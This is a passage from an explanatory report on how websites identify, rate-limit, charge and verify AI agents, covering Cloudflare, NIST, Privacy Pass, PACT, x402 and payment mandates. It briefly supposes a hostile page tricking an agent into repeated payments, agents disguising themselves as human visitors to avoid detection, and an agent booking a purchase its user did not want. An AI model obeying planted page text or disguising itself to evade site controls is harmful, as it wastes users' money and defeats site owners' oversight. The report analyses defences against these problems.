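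Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published on 5 November 2026, lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites. Its author, Bryan Becker, proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites would keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. According to Rijo, the paper is mainly about agents that run in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A site could once ask people to switch off an intermediary such as a VPN, but Becker argues that this will stop working when most visits come through agents.

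The principle doesn't settle how much a site should learn about a user. When someone browses a shop without logging in, the shop sees an IP address and perhaps a cookie, but no name. That is enough to recognise one browser and block it. An agent's operator could restore that ability by sending the shop a fixed random number for each user. A shop that demanded the names of agents' users would be asking for more than it gets from direct visitors. The paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Some such scale seems necessary, since a newspaper needs to know much less about a reader than a bank does about a customer.

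Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take this work to the IETF and other standards bodies. Cloudflare has not named the members. Whether Meta and OpenAI are members matters a lot, because only the operator of a cloud-hosted agent can tell a site that two logged-out visits came from the same user.

Cloudflare had already launched an identity service, cloudflare.pay, in August. It gives a user a permanent web address that programs can read (Roberts, 2026, *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*). The user can assign the address to several agents, and a merchant can then confirm whom they work for. Users may stay pseudonymous, and the identity is optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*), so a thief can leave it out. The service is more useful to a loyal customer who wants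 the shop to recognise their agent.

### What NIST has produced

The US standards agency, NIST, began its own project in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to apply existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, to AI agents. Their questions included how an agent could prove it had authority to take a particular action, and how to link that action to a person's approval so that nobody could deny it later.

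The agency received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project, a laboratory demonstration followed by a practical guide, was still being planned. NIST had separately requested information about securing AI agents. In response, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, warned that agents and their users expect more detailed control than current identity systems provide.

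Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finished guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These matter here because a thief can use an ordinary access token as easily as its owner. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) used the public comments to warn companies against repeating old mistakes. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* lists some of these mistakes, including shared passwords, long-lived tokens and so many approval requests that users stop paying attention. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

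Booth and colleagues limited the first phase of this work to agents inside businesses, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources, so the work will help the shop with 10,000 agent customers late, if at all. Later phases may cover public-facing and personal agents.

### Who can connect a person's visits

A shop can hold a customer to account only if it can recognise that customer again. If other shops recognise the customer by the same identifier, they can combine their records into a profile.

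| Identifier | Can two shops match their records? | Who else could connect the visits? |
|---|---|---|
| Email address from an ordinary login | Yes | The identity provider |
| Pseudonym that differs at each site | No | The identity provider |
| Hashed User ID | No | Probably Cloudflare, which generates it |
| cloudflare.pay address | Yes, if the user shows it to both | Probably Cloudflare |
| Chan and colleagues' instance ID | Yes, for one session | The agent's operator |

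An instance ID lasts for only one session, but a personal assistant's session could run for months, so the ID could be used to track its user. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to that of tracking cookies. They add that advertisers could try to influence the agent to recommend their products to its user. They also worry that companies would rank users by traits that merely correlate with fraud and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

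South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym, so that an airline and a hotel can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The sites may still be able to match them if the traveller gives both the same card number or home address. The identity provider can also link the user's logins, because it handles all of them. A verifiable credential, a signed statement that the user keeps and shows directly to each site, could address this. The provider then need not learn which sites the user visits, and the user can reveal one fact, such as being over 18, without the rest. But websites would have to adopt a less familiar system, and many already support OpenID Connect.

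Pseudonyms also protect thieves. A shop that bans the card thief can't warn the next shop, because the thief has a different pseudonym there. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view of this conflict as a trilemma, in which a system can be at most two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable.

For cloud-hosted agents, the operator can partly solve this problem. The shop can report the thief's pseudonym to the operator, which knows the account behind it and can close that account for every shop at once. The shops never learn who the thief is or share records of their other customers. Users lose little extra privacy, since the operator's own browser already loads every page their agents visit. However, the operator must act on the report, and Chan and colleagues warn that some may not respond.

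## Limiting visitors that do not identify themselves

Signatures and delegation tokens help a site only when an agent's operator chooses to use them. Many programs send neither, and some, like xAI's fetcher, present themselves as ordinary browsers. A site can still count these visitors' requests, give them a test, or watch how they move around the page.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests one visitor can make in a given time. The server keeps a count for each visitor and answers with HTTP status code 429 when the count passes the cap. If a visitor has not logged in, the server usually counts by IP address.

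Suppose the airline has 36,000 fare pages, one for each combination of route and date, and allows each address 60 requests a minute. A scraper using one address needs ten hours to copy them all. If it spreads the work over 1,000 addresses, it needs 36 seconds, and no address exceeds the limit.

| Addresses | Shortest time within the limit | Requests per address per hour if the scraper takes ten hours |
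|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 3,600 |
| 10 | 1 hour | 360 |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 3.6 |

A slower scraper is even harder to detect. If it spreads the job over ten hours, each of its 1,000 addresses requests only 3.6 pages an hour, which looks like a customer casually browsing flights. To stop the scraper from going any faster, the airline would have to lower its limit to 3.6 requests an hour per address. A traveller comparing fares for each day of one week would then hit the limit when searching for the fourth day's fares.

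Address limits also restrict people who share an address. If 200 people in an office use one connection, the original limit leaves each person 18 pages an hour. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, notes that sites routinely block VPN users, sometimes only as a side effect of counting by address.

Limits on accounts are harder to get around than limits on IP addresses. Mozilla argues that a rate limit works only if it counts something scarce, and an account with a confirmed phone number is harder to get than an IP address. Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs let a site single out one account behind a shared agent. But the visitor has to log in first, which takes time and gives up some privacy. Account limits also miss anyone who registers many accounts, and they don't protect pages that are open to everyone.

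### CAPTCHAs and proof of work

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. It takes every visitor some time, and Cloudflare says that people on phones have particular trouble with it. A picture test also shuts out blind people unless the site offers an alternative. CAPTCHAs still block simple scripts but no longer reliably stop capable agents.

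A proof-of-work page makes each visit use computing time. The server sends the browser a random text, and the browser must find a number that, when appended to the text, produces a hash starting with a certain count of zeros. The browser can only find one by trial and error. If the hash must start with 16 binary zeros, this takes 65,536 attempts on average, while the server can check the answer with a single calculation.

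The puzzle makes people wait briefly, or longer on an old phone, and shuts out anyone who has switched off scripts. The cost to a scraper is small. If the puzzle takes one second and the airline demands a new solution for every page, copying 36,000 pages takes ten hours of processor time, which costs 50 cents on a processor rented at five cents an hour. That rate might discourage someone copying the whole web, but not someone who wants this airline's fares.

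Proof of work stops programs that don't run scripts. These probably include the AI companies' fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested, which never downloaded the script file on the test pages, so the airline would lose some visits made for its own customers. Proof of work doesn't test whether a visitor is a person, so it lets through any visitor prepared to spend the computing time, including agents that use a full browser.

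### Telling agents from people by behaviour

A site can also run a script that records technical details of the visitor's browser and how the visitor uses it. A browser fingerprint combines details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint comes from typing, scrolling and pointer movements.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well these fingerprints separate agents from people. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven agents made about 1,000 visits each. The commercial agents were Atlas and ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI, Claude for Chrome from Anthropic, Comet from Perplexity, and Manus from Meta, and the open-source ones were Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers also had 56 students do each task three times on their own computers.

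The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each visit. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. There was one group for people and one for each of the seven agents. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when it misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it.

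| Test | Browser features | Behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.82 | 0.9994 | 1.00 |
| New task: forum | Not tested | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| New task: flight booking | Not tested | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| New task: shopping | Not tested | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Browser features did worst on the familiar tasks because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the page. Some agents pasted whole phrases into forms, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly.

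The behavioural scores fell sharply when the classifier was tested on a task it hadn't been trained on, as would happen on a real site using a ready-made detector. Part of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a site than mistaking a customer for an agent. The scores fell much less when the classifier used both kinds of feature, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers ran the local agents on a few of their own machines, so those machines' fingerprints were already in the training data. An agent in a customer's own browser would have the customer's fingerprint.

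Detection also takes time. Using behaviour alone, it took about three minutes to reach full accuracy, by which time most agents had finished their tasks. Adding browser features cut this to one minute. A fetcher that loads one page and leaves gives the site almost no behaviour to study.

For a site that wants to block agents, false alarms are the main problem. Suppose the airline gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches every agent but also flags 1% of people. It would block 990 people along with the 1,000 agents. A group of 56 undergraduates is too small and too uniform to show how often this would happen. For instance, people whose password managers fill in forms may look more like agents than the students did.

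Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. None of the seven agents tried to avoid detection, but developers could make future versions behave more like people. The classifier also can't identify an agent that was missing from its training data, though it might still detect that the visitor isn't a person.

The researchers then switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents to the site again. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably recognised it because it identified itself. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products. Comparing the free tools with FP-Agent is also somewhat unfair, because FP-Agent had trained on the same agents and site.

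### How an anonymous token works

Websites try to identify visitors mostly to stop them from taking too much. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm by operating at scale, so a site needs to know only whether each visitor stays within a reasonable limit. Anonymous tokens can show this without revealing anything else about the visitor. The main standard for them, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018, when its developers wanted to spare users of the anonymous Tor network from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Cryptography Engineering (2026) calls it the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard, with users including Apple, Google and the Brave browser.

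Cloudflare has described how an AI company could use such tokens to give each of its users a quota, for example 100 requests an hour:

1. The user logs in with the AI company, which checks how many tokens the account has received in the past hour. If the number is below 100, the user's software may request another from the issuer, the organisation that signs tokens.
2. The software picks a long random number and disguises it, a step called blinding.
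3. The issuer signs the disguised number without learning the original and sends back the signature.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature are the token.
5. The software sends the token to the airline with a request. The airline checks the signature with the issuer's public key, makes sure nobody has spent the number before, and records it as spent.

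This example uses small numbers to show how an issuer can sign a number without seeing it. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeps the 7 secret. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

The user's software picks 5 as its random number and 2 as its disguise. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, to the issuer. The issuer calculates 7⁷, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The software divides 28 by its disguise, 2, to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

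The issuer saw only the 7 and the 28, so it can't recognise the 5 and the 14 when someone spends them. The 7 could equally have come from 13 with a disguise of 4, since 13 × 4³ also leaves a remainder of 7. Anyone could work out the secret power for numbers this small, so real issuers divide by a number more than 600 digits long.

The quota holds because the AI company counts tokens as it hands them out and the airline accepts each one only once. Neither can match a token to a user, even if they compare records. A scraper with one account would need 360 hours to copy the airline's 36,000 fare pages, however many IP addresses it used. With 1,000 accounts, it could again copy them quickly, so the AI company has to make it hard for anyone to get many accounts. Cloudflare expects the company to be careful about this, because an issuer could stop trusting a company that let too many tokens through.

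With a cloud-hosted agent, the blinding hides users from the airline but not from the agent's operator, which runs the browser.

### Credentials that keep a balance

Single-use tokens have drawbacks that Cloudflare considers serious for agents. Each token takes about half a kilobyte of data to issue, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A user can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare records and link the visits. And if a site detects an attack, it can refuse that request but can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

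One newer design is the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC). The issuer signs once, and the user's software can then make a fixed number of requests to each site that can't be linked to each other. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing one credential good for 1,000 requests took the server 1.35 milliseconds, while issuing 1,000 single-use tokens took 99 milliseconds with the fastest method. However, checking each request takes longer than with single-use tokens, and an ARC can't be cancelled.

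An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a balance of credits. When the user makes a request, their software proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. The site subtracts some credits and returns a renewed credential. It might subtract very few credits for a normal request and many for a suspicious one, and it can cut off an attacker by refusing to renew the credential. The user can make only one request at a time because each request needs the credential returned after the previous one.

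Cloudflare proposes that an agent present an ARC on its first visit to a site and receive an ACT for later requests. Both credentials currently require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACTs as a way to limit AI agents.

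### PACT

An AI company can vouch for its own users, but most visitors to a website come from elsewhere. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let many kinds of organisation vouch for people across the web. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla filed the original proposal with W3C's Anti-Fraud group in December 2025 (W3C, 2025). Cloudflare hosted a workshop on it in London in May 2026. On 22 June, Cloudflare announced that it was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google's Chrome team, Microsoft's Edge team and the shopping platform Shopify (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Apple, which has its own token system, was not among the named partners.

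The technical design has a different name, MoLE. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) appeared as an IETF draft on 6 July, together with a draft on the cryptography. Individuals at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare wrote both drafts, and the IETF page for the architecture lists no working group. The IETF has set up a mailing list to discuss the design. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported at the end of July that nobody could use the system yet.

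In PACT, an organisation that already knows a user is called an Anchor, and the voucher it gives the user is called an Endorsement. A Moderator enforces a site's limits and can be the site itself. Suppose a newspaper gives each subscriber's browser one Endorsement a month. When a subscriber first visits the airline, the browser proves that it holds an Endorsement from one of the Anchors the airline trusts, without revealing which one. The airline accepts each Endorsement only once. In exchange, it issues a Credential, which works much like an ACT and has a hidden balance that the airline can raise or lower during the visit.

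This exchange takes some of the airline server's computing time, and an attacker could flood the server with fake Endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest making the sender solve a proof-of-work puzzle, so that sending a fake takes at least as much computing time as rejecting it.

A scraper would have to collect Endorsements instead of addresses. If the airline allows each new Credential 36 fare searches, the scraper needs 1,000 Endorsements to run 36,000 searches. If every Endorsement requires a $5 newspaper subscription, that costs $5,000. If the airline also trusts an Anchor that endorses anyone with a free email account, the price could fall to almost nothing. The airline can't give those visitors a smaller allowance, because it can't see which Anchor they used. Mozilla accepts that the starting allowance therefore has to suit the weakest Anchor on the list.

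PACT's designers intend it for agents too. Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants in the London workshop thought AI agents in browsers fell under the same main purpose of reducing friction for users. An agent could carry its user's Credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. The site couldn't tell from the Credential whether the person or the agent was acting. Alternatively, an agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents, and sites could decide separately whether to trust that Anchor.

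Anonymity limits what a site can do about abuse. Rescorla and Barnes, whose proposal for anonymous bots builds on the same design, acknowledge that a site couldn't ban a particular bot by name or audit its behaviour. The site would also find it harder to notice patterns across many visits, such as someone trying stolen passwords on one account after another. It could still fall back on IP addresses and fingerprints, but these would have the same weaknesses they have today.

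### Who gets to vouch for visitors

The strongest opposition to PACT concerns the power of the organisations that issue tokens. Google faced the same objection over Web Environment Integrity, a proposal it abandoned in 2023. Under that plan, a visitor's device would have identified its browser, operating system and hardware to each site, and a third party called an attester would have guaranteed the information. The attester could have decided which devices and systems counted as genuine, and sites could have admitted only browsers on an approved list. Mozilla says such lists would have made it virtually impossible to build a new browser.

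Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, already rely on approved hardware. The tokens hide the user's identity and prevent visits from being linked to each other, but a person can get one only with an Apple device running software that Apple permits.

rud.is (2026), a blog by someone who works on internet-wide measurement, argues that PACT would create the same kind of gatekeeper, with organisations that vouch for people in place of those that vouch for devices. Tokens would begin as a convenience that lets their holders skip a CAPTCHA. As more people carried them, each site would grow a little more suspicious of visitors without one, until those visitors could hardly get in anywhere. No company would ever have decided to require tokens. The people affected would include Tor users and owners of old or unusual browsers, along with web archives and security researchers whose programs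 have no account with anyone.

The post also predicts a trade in tokens, since anything that gets a program past a site's defences is worth selling. Issuers could respond by giving tokens only to approved hardware, which would turn PACT into the system that Google abandoned.

PACT's designers had considered much of this. Any website can become an Anchor, and each Moderator picks the Anchors it trusts, so no single company decides who gets in. Because a Moderator can't see which Anchor a visitor used, it can't favour customers of one trusted Anchor over those of another. Visitors with no Endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. Schlesinger and colleagues add that PACT doesn't change sites' existing ability to refuse anyone they like. They concede that large Moderators would have an advantage because such Moderators see more of each visitor's behaviour.

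This is a good answer to the objection that PACT ties access to particular devices, since a newspaper subscription works on any computer. But the draft doesn't stop a site from trusting only Anchors that require approved hardware, and a site with a token-trading problem might well do so. Smaller Anchors would also have to earn sites' trust. Mozilla proposes a system that tells a site how much abuse comes through each Anchor without exposing individual visitors, and warns that sites without this information may accept only a few Anchors they consider safe. The section on that system in the July draft is only a placeholder.

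The promise to visitors without an Endorsement is also weak. Mozilla wants PACT partly because CAPTCHAs no longer keep bots out, so a site that adopts PACT has little reason to keep accepting solved CAPTCHAs. If the site stops accepting them, a Tor user who wants to read one page will first need an account with the site or with an organisation it trusts.

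## Payment gates and agent purchases

A visitor with no signature, account or token can still offer money. An agent may have to pay at two points in a task. A site's owner may charge it to read a page, because a program doesn't look at the advertisements that would otherwise fund the page. The agent may also need to buy something, such as a plane ticket. The airline welcomes the sale but needs to know that the agent is buying for a real customer.

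### One exchange with code 402

Suppose a newspaper charges crawlers one cent an article through pay per crawl, the trial that Cloudflare began in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for crawler operators, shows the messages involved. The crawler requests an article and signs the request with Web Bot Auth. The server withholds the article and replies with a price:

```
HTTP/2 402
crawler-price: USD 0.01
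```

If the crawler's operator has set it to accept that price, the crawler sends a second signed request with an extra line:

```
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
```

The server then sends the article, with a note of the charge:

```
HTTP/2 200
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

The crawler can also skip the first round by naming the most it will pay, in a line called crawler-max-price. If it offers five cents for a one-cent article, it pays one cent.

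Payment happens after this exchange. The second request is a promise to pay, and its signature identifies the crawler, so nobody can run up a bill in another crawler's name. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the newspaper. A newspaper can also "charge" a crawler whose operator has no billing account. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes this as equivalent to a block, except that the response indicates that the crawler could get access later by paying.

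In x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, an agent pays for a page before receiving it. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, describes the steps. The server's 402 reply gives the price, the accepted currency and where to pay. The agent repeats its request with proof of payment, usually a signed authorisation to transfer the money. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, and the server sends the page. The currency is normally a stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, and it goes directly into the seller's wallet.

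The buyer needs no account with the seller, so a newspaper can sell one article to an agent it has no other dealings with. The payment also has no chargeback, the procedure by which a bank reverses a card payment. That protects the newspaper from buyers who read the article and then dispute the charge, but an agent that pays for an empty page has no automatic way to get a refund.

### Who sets the price and who collects

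Two other proposals rely on a file that the site publishes. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that links to a licence. A site can use the licence to ask for attribution, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee for each AI answer that uses the page. A non-profit called the RSL Collective offers to negotiate for many publishers at once, as music-rights societies do for songwriters. The licence doesn't stop anyone from fetching the page, so a site that wants to block unlicensed crawlers needs a server or CDN that refuses them.

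Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, proposes a price list with a way to enforce it on the site's own server, so that the owner doesn't have to route traffic through a company such as Cloudflare. A newspaper could publish this:

```
Path: /news/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.01 USD/request

Path: /archive/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent charge 0.05 USD/request
Purpose: train-ai deny
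```

A visitor signs its request and includes its purpose in the signed text. If the list sets a price for that purpose, the visitor must attach a voucher bought beforehand from a payment service the newspaper accepts. The server checks the voucher, sends the page and adds a signed receipt recording who fetched what, for which declared purpose and on which terms. In Chowdhury's tests, all this added at most 0.65 milliseconds to a request.

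Under the rules for /news/, a training crawler that signs its requests and states its purpose pays a cent an article, while one that doesn't sign gets the same articles free. The sample file in the proposal has the same loophole. The newspaper could close the loophole by requiring signatures everywhere, but that would also turn away ordinary readers, whose browsers don't sign requests. Chowdhury accepts that the design can't stop unsigned scraping or prove that a declared purpose is true. Visitors still have a reason to sign, because only signed visitors can get paid pages, use a reader's subscription or collect receipts.

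| | Who sets the price | Who collects | What happens to a visitor that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | The site, with one price for the whole domain | Cloudflare | Gets a 402 and no page |
| x402 | The seller, for each page or service | The seller, directly | Gets a 402 and no page |
| RSL | The publisher, or the RSL Collective for its members | The publisher or the Collective | Gets the page, unless the site also blocks it |
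| terms.txt | The site, by path and purpose | A payment service the site accepts | If signed, gets a 402. If unsigned, gets the page or a 403, depending on the path |

The top two rows have their own weakness if the site is free for human readers. The server has to detect that a visitor is a program before it can charge it, so a scraper that passes for a person using Chrome gets the page for free.

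CDNs are now combining these methods. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway uses x402 and will let a site set different prices for different requests. One planned rule would charge only visitors who haven't logged in, showing them a price instead of the usual demand for a login. Amazon's cloud business has partnered with Coinbase to add a feature to its web firewall that charges for AI traffic, according to The Sociable's *Cloudflare and AWS push for a new payment model* (2026).

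### One fetch, ten thousand answers

If the newspaper charges per fetch, its income is proportional to readership only when the AI company fetches the article again for each reader. Chen and colleagues found that several companies instead keep a copy and use it to answer other customers. Suppose the newspaper charges one cent a fetch, and 10,000 people ask a chatbot about the same article in one day, at a steady rate.

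| How long the company keeps its copy | Fetches in the day | Newspaper earns | Price per fetch needed to earn $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps no copy | 10,000 | $100 | $0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | $0.48 | $2.08 |
| 24 hours | 1 | $0.01 | $100 |

The newspaper could raise its price to $2.08, but it would have to guess how many people each copy serves. A start-up whose assistant needs the article for one customer would pay the same $2.08 as a company that uses each copy to answer more than 200 people. High prices per fetch therefore favour the largest buyers.

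Better information about changes will reduce the number of fetches further. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. If the article changes twice during the day, a crawler with perfect hints needs three fetches, worth three cents. This saves both sides much unnecessary traffic, but a newspaper that charges by the fetch loses most of its income from fetches.

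Cloudflare has responded by charging for uses of content instead of crawler visits. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The 10,000 answers then count as 10,000 uses, however many times the crawler visited. But as Southern (2026) points out in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, the newspaper depends on the AI company's own figures. If the company reported only 5,000 uses, the newspaper would lose half its money and couldn't tell from its server log. Chowdhury suggests comparing receipts with the sources that chatbots cite, which might expose gross cheating but can't count private conversations.

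### What anyone has paid so far

There is no public revenue figure for pay per crawl, Pay Per Use or RSL. In their report on Cloudflare's first year of charging crawlers, Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but don't say how many crawlers pay by the page or how much they have paid. They describe most licensing as bespoke and unlikely to replace the revenue publishers are losing. terms.txt is a prototype that Chowdhury has not yet tested on real traffic.

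More is known about x402, because its payments are visible on public blockchains. Even so, the totals vary widely.

| Source | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, after adjustments |
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón (2026), *AI agents are on a shopping spree* | More than 138 million, on one blockchain | Not given |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge (2026), *Who’s Actually Paying?* | 198.9 million, on three blockchains | $52.7 million |

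Some of the difference arises because the companies covered different dates and blockchains. A larger difficulty is that a payment record doesn't show what kind of program paid. Chainalysis treats the payers as agents and sees a maturing market. More than 87% of payments were under ten cents. By the third quarter of 2026, a typical new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025.

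Hodge is much more sceptical, and his method is more convincing. He removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That eliminated about half the money, leaving $25.6 million. He then looked for payments that resembled an agent's, mainly small amounts that varied as an agent's purchases would. He classed 7.5% of the remaining money as agentic under a loose test and 0.6% under a strict one, which puts agents' spending between $154,000 and $1.9 million over about 16 months. The estimate may be low, because an agent that always buys the same service looks like a simple script. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against treating the number of payments as a measure of adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high count can fake one.

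Little of this money seems to pay for reading web pages. Hodge's main categories are AI services, financial services, data feeds and speculative tokens, and in late 2025 speculation dominated. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway is in closed beta for sellers in the United States. Cloudflare names its own AI Gateway, the search company Ceramic.ai and the investing site Stocktwits among the first sellers, which charge for AI tokens, data interfaces and tools. These businesses were already used to selling by the request, whereas a newspaper has to persuade buyers to pay for something that many of them now take for free.

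Cloudflare and Coinbase announced a foundation to promote the x402 protocol, along with a proposal for deferred payment, in Allen, Whiteside and colleagues' *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. The foundation launched under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

### Wallets and spending limits

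Hodge notes that no person reviews an x402 payment before it goes through, so the process leaves no room for a bank's usual confirmation step. Because an agent can waste money without asking, the user has to set spending limits in advance.

Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a two-part wallet. A person holds the main account and creates a "virtual wallet" for each agent, with an allowance, a maximum for any single payment and a list of approved sellers. If an agent reaches its limit, it can ask the person for more. Users could claim a name for their wallet at launch, but most of these features were still to come.

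Suppose a user gives a research agent $10, with a limit of five cents per payment. At one cent a page, the agent can read 1,000 pages. If a hostile page tricks it into paying a worthless site repeatedly, the user loses at most $10. Unlike the spending limit in a delegation token, the money in a wallet can't be spent at two shops at once.

Such limits cap the loss from a bad decision but don't improve the decision. They are also optional, as Roberts reports, and a user who finds them annoying can raise them.

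Revoking an agent's access stops only future payments. The owner of a Cloudflare account will be able to withdraw money from the wallet, but a stablecoin payment that has already gone through stays with the seller. A customer who paid by card can ask the bank to reverse the payment. A signed permission to buy is harder to withdraw than money in a wallet, because it works until it expires unless the merchant checks whether it has been cancelled.

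### What each party to a purchase signs

An airline that receives an order from an agent wants to know that the agent is genuine and that the cardholder wants the ticket. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay deal mainly with the agent. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that both add rules to Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent's developer registers it with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory.
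2. The agent signs its requests to the airline and includes a tag, "agent-browser-auth" if it is looking around or "agent-payer-auth" if it is paying.
3. Each signature must contain a nonce, the single-use value that Web Bot Auth leaves optional.
4. The airline, or Cloudflare acting for it, finds the key in the network's directory and checks the signature, the time, the nonce and the tag.

The airline can also link the agent to a customer and tell it how to pay, for example with a network token, a substitute for the card number. Some details still need fixing. Lohe and Allen's sample request for browsing carries the ordinary "web-bot-auth" tag, so it would fail their own check. The sample signature also covers only the site's name and the page's address, which is enough for browsing, but a signature for a payment needs to cover the price and the basket too.

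Cloudflare plans to offer merchants a rule that admits every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, even if the site blocks most other automated traffic. A small developer's access to a site could then depend more on registering with a card network than on how its agent behaves there. Lohe and Allen don't describe what a developer must do to qualify.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the cardholder's wishes in signed statements called mandates. A traveller can use an Intent Mandate to approve a kind of purchase before the agent has found one, such as a return flight to New York for up to $400. In a Cart Mandate, the traveller approves an exact basket and price. The airline signs the checkout it offers, so it can't later claim to have offered a different fare. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly keeps a record of what the shopper authorised.

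| | Who signs | What the airline can check before accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol, Agent Pay | The agent | The card network knows this agent, the request is fresh, and the agent says it is paying |
| AP2 Intent Mandate | The traveller | The order falls within the traveller's written limits |
| AP2 Cart Mandate | The traveller, after the airline has signed the checkout | The traveller approved this basket at this price |
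| Verifiable Intent | The shopper's side | The order matches the recorded authorisation |

An airline would ideally check both the agent and the mandate, because a registered agent may have misunderstood its user, and an agent the user never chose could obtain a genuine mandate.

None of this helps an agent that can't load the shop's pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports visits to 555 merchants' sites by programs that openly named themselves. At 105 sites, the programs couldn't read even the home page. This happened at 29% of retailers and 43% of the 35 travel sites. The programs didn't use the card networks' signatures, so some of these merchants might admit a registered agent. But the results suggest that an agent that only gives its name often does worse than one that passes for its user.

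### A valid signature on the wrong order

Suppose a traveller tells an agent, "Book me a refundable hotel near the conference for under $600." The agent's software turns this into an Intent Mandate with a city, two dates and a limit of $600, and the traveller signs it without noticing that "refundable" is missing. The agent then books a $560 room that can't be cancelled. The booking still passes every check, because the mandate is genuine, the price is within the limit, the hotel has signed the checkout and the card network recognises the agent.

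A Cart Mandate narrows this gap because the traveller sees the actual room before signing, but it also removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an offer matches the instruction even if it reads everything. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay was affordable. They also tested whether 330 online shops published enough for an agent to work out a total price, and only 18 did. The test did not cover checkout, where an agent would often see the full total before paying. Refund terms are a bigger problem, because they may be on a separate page that the agent never opens.

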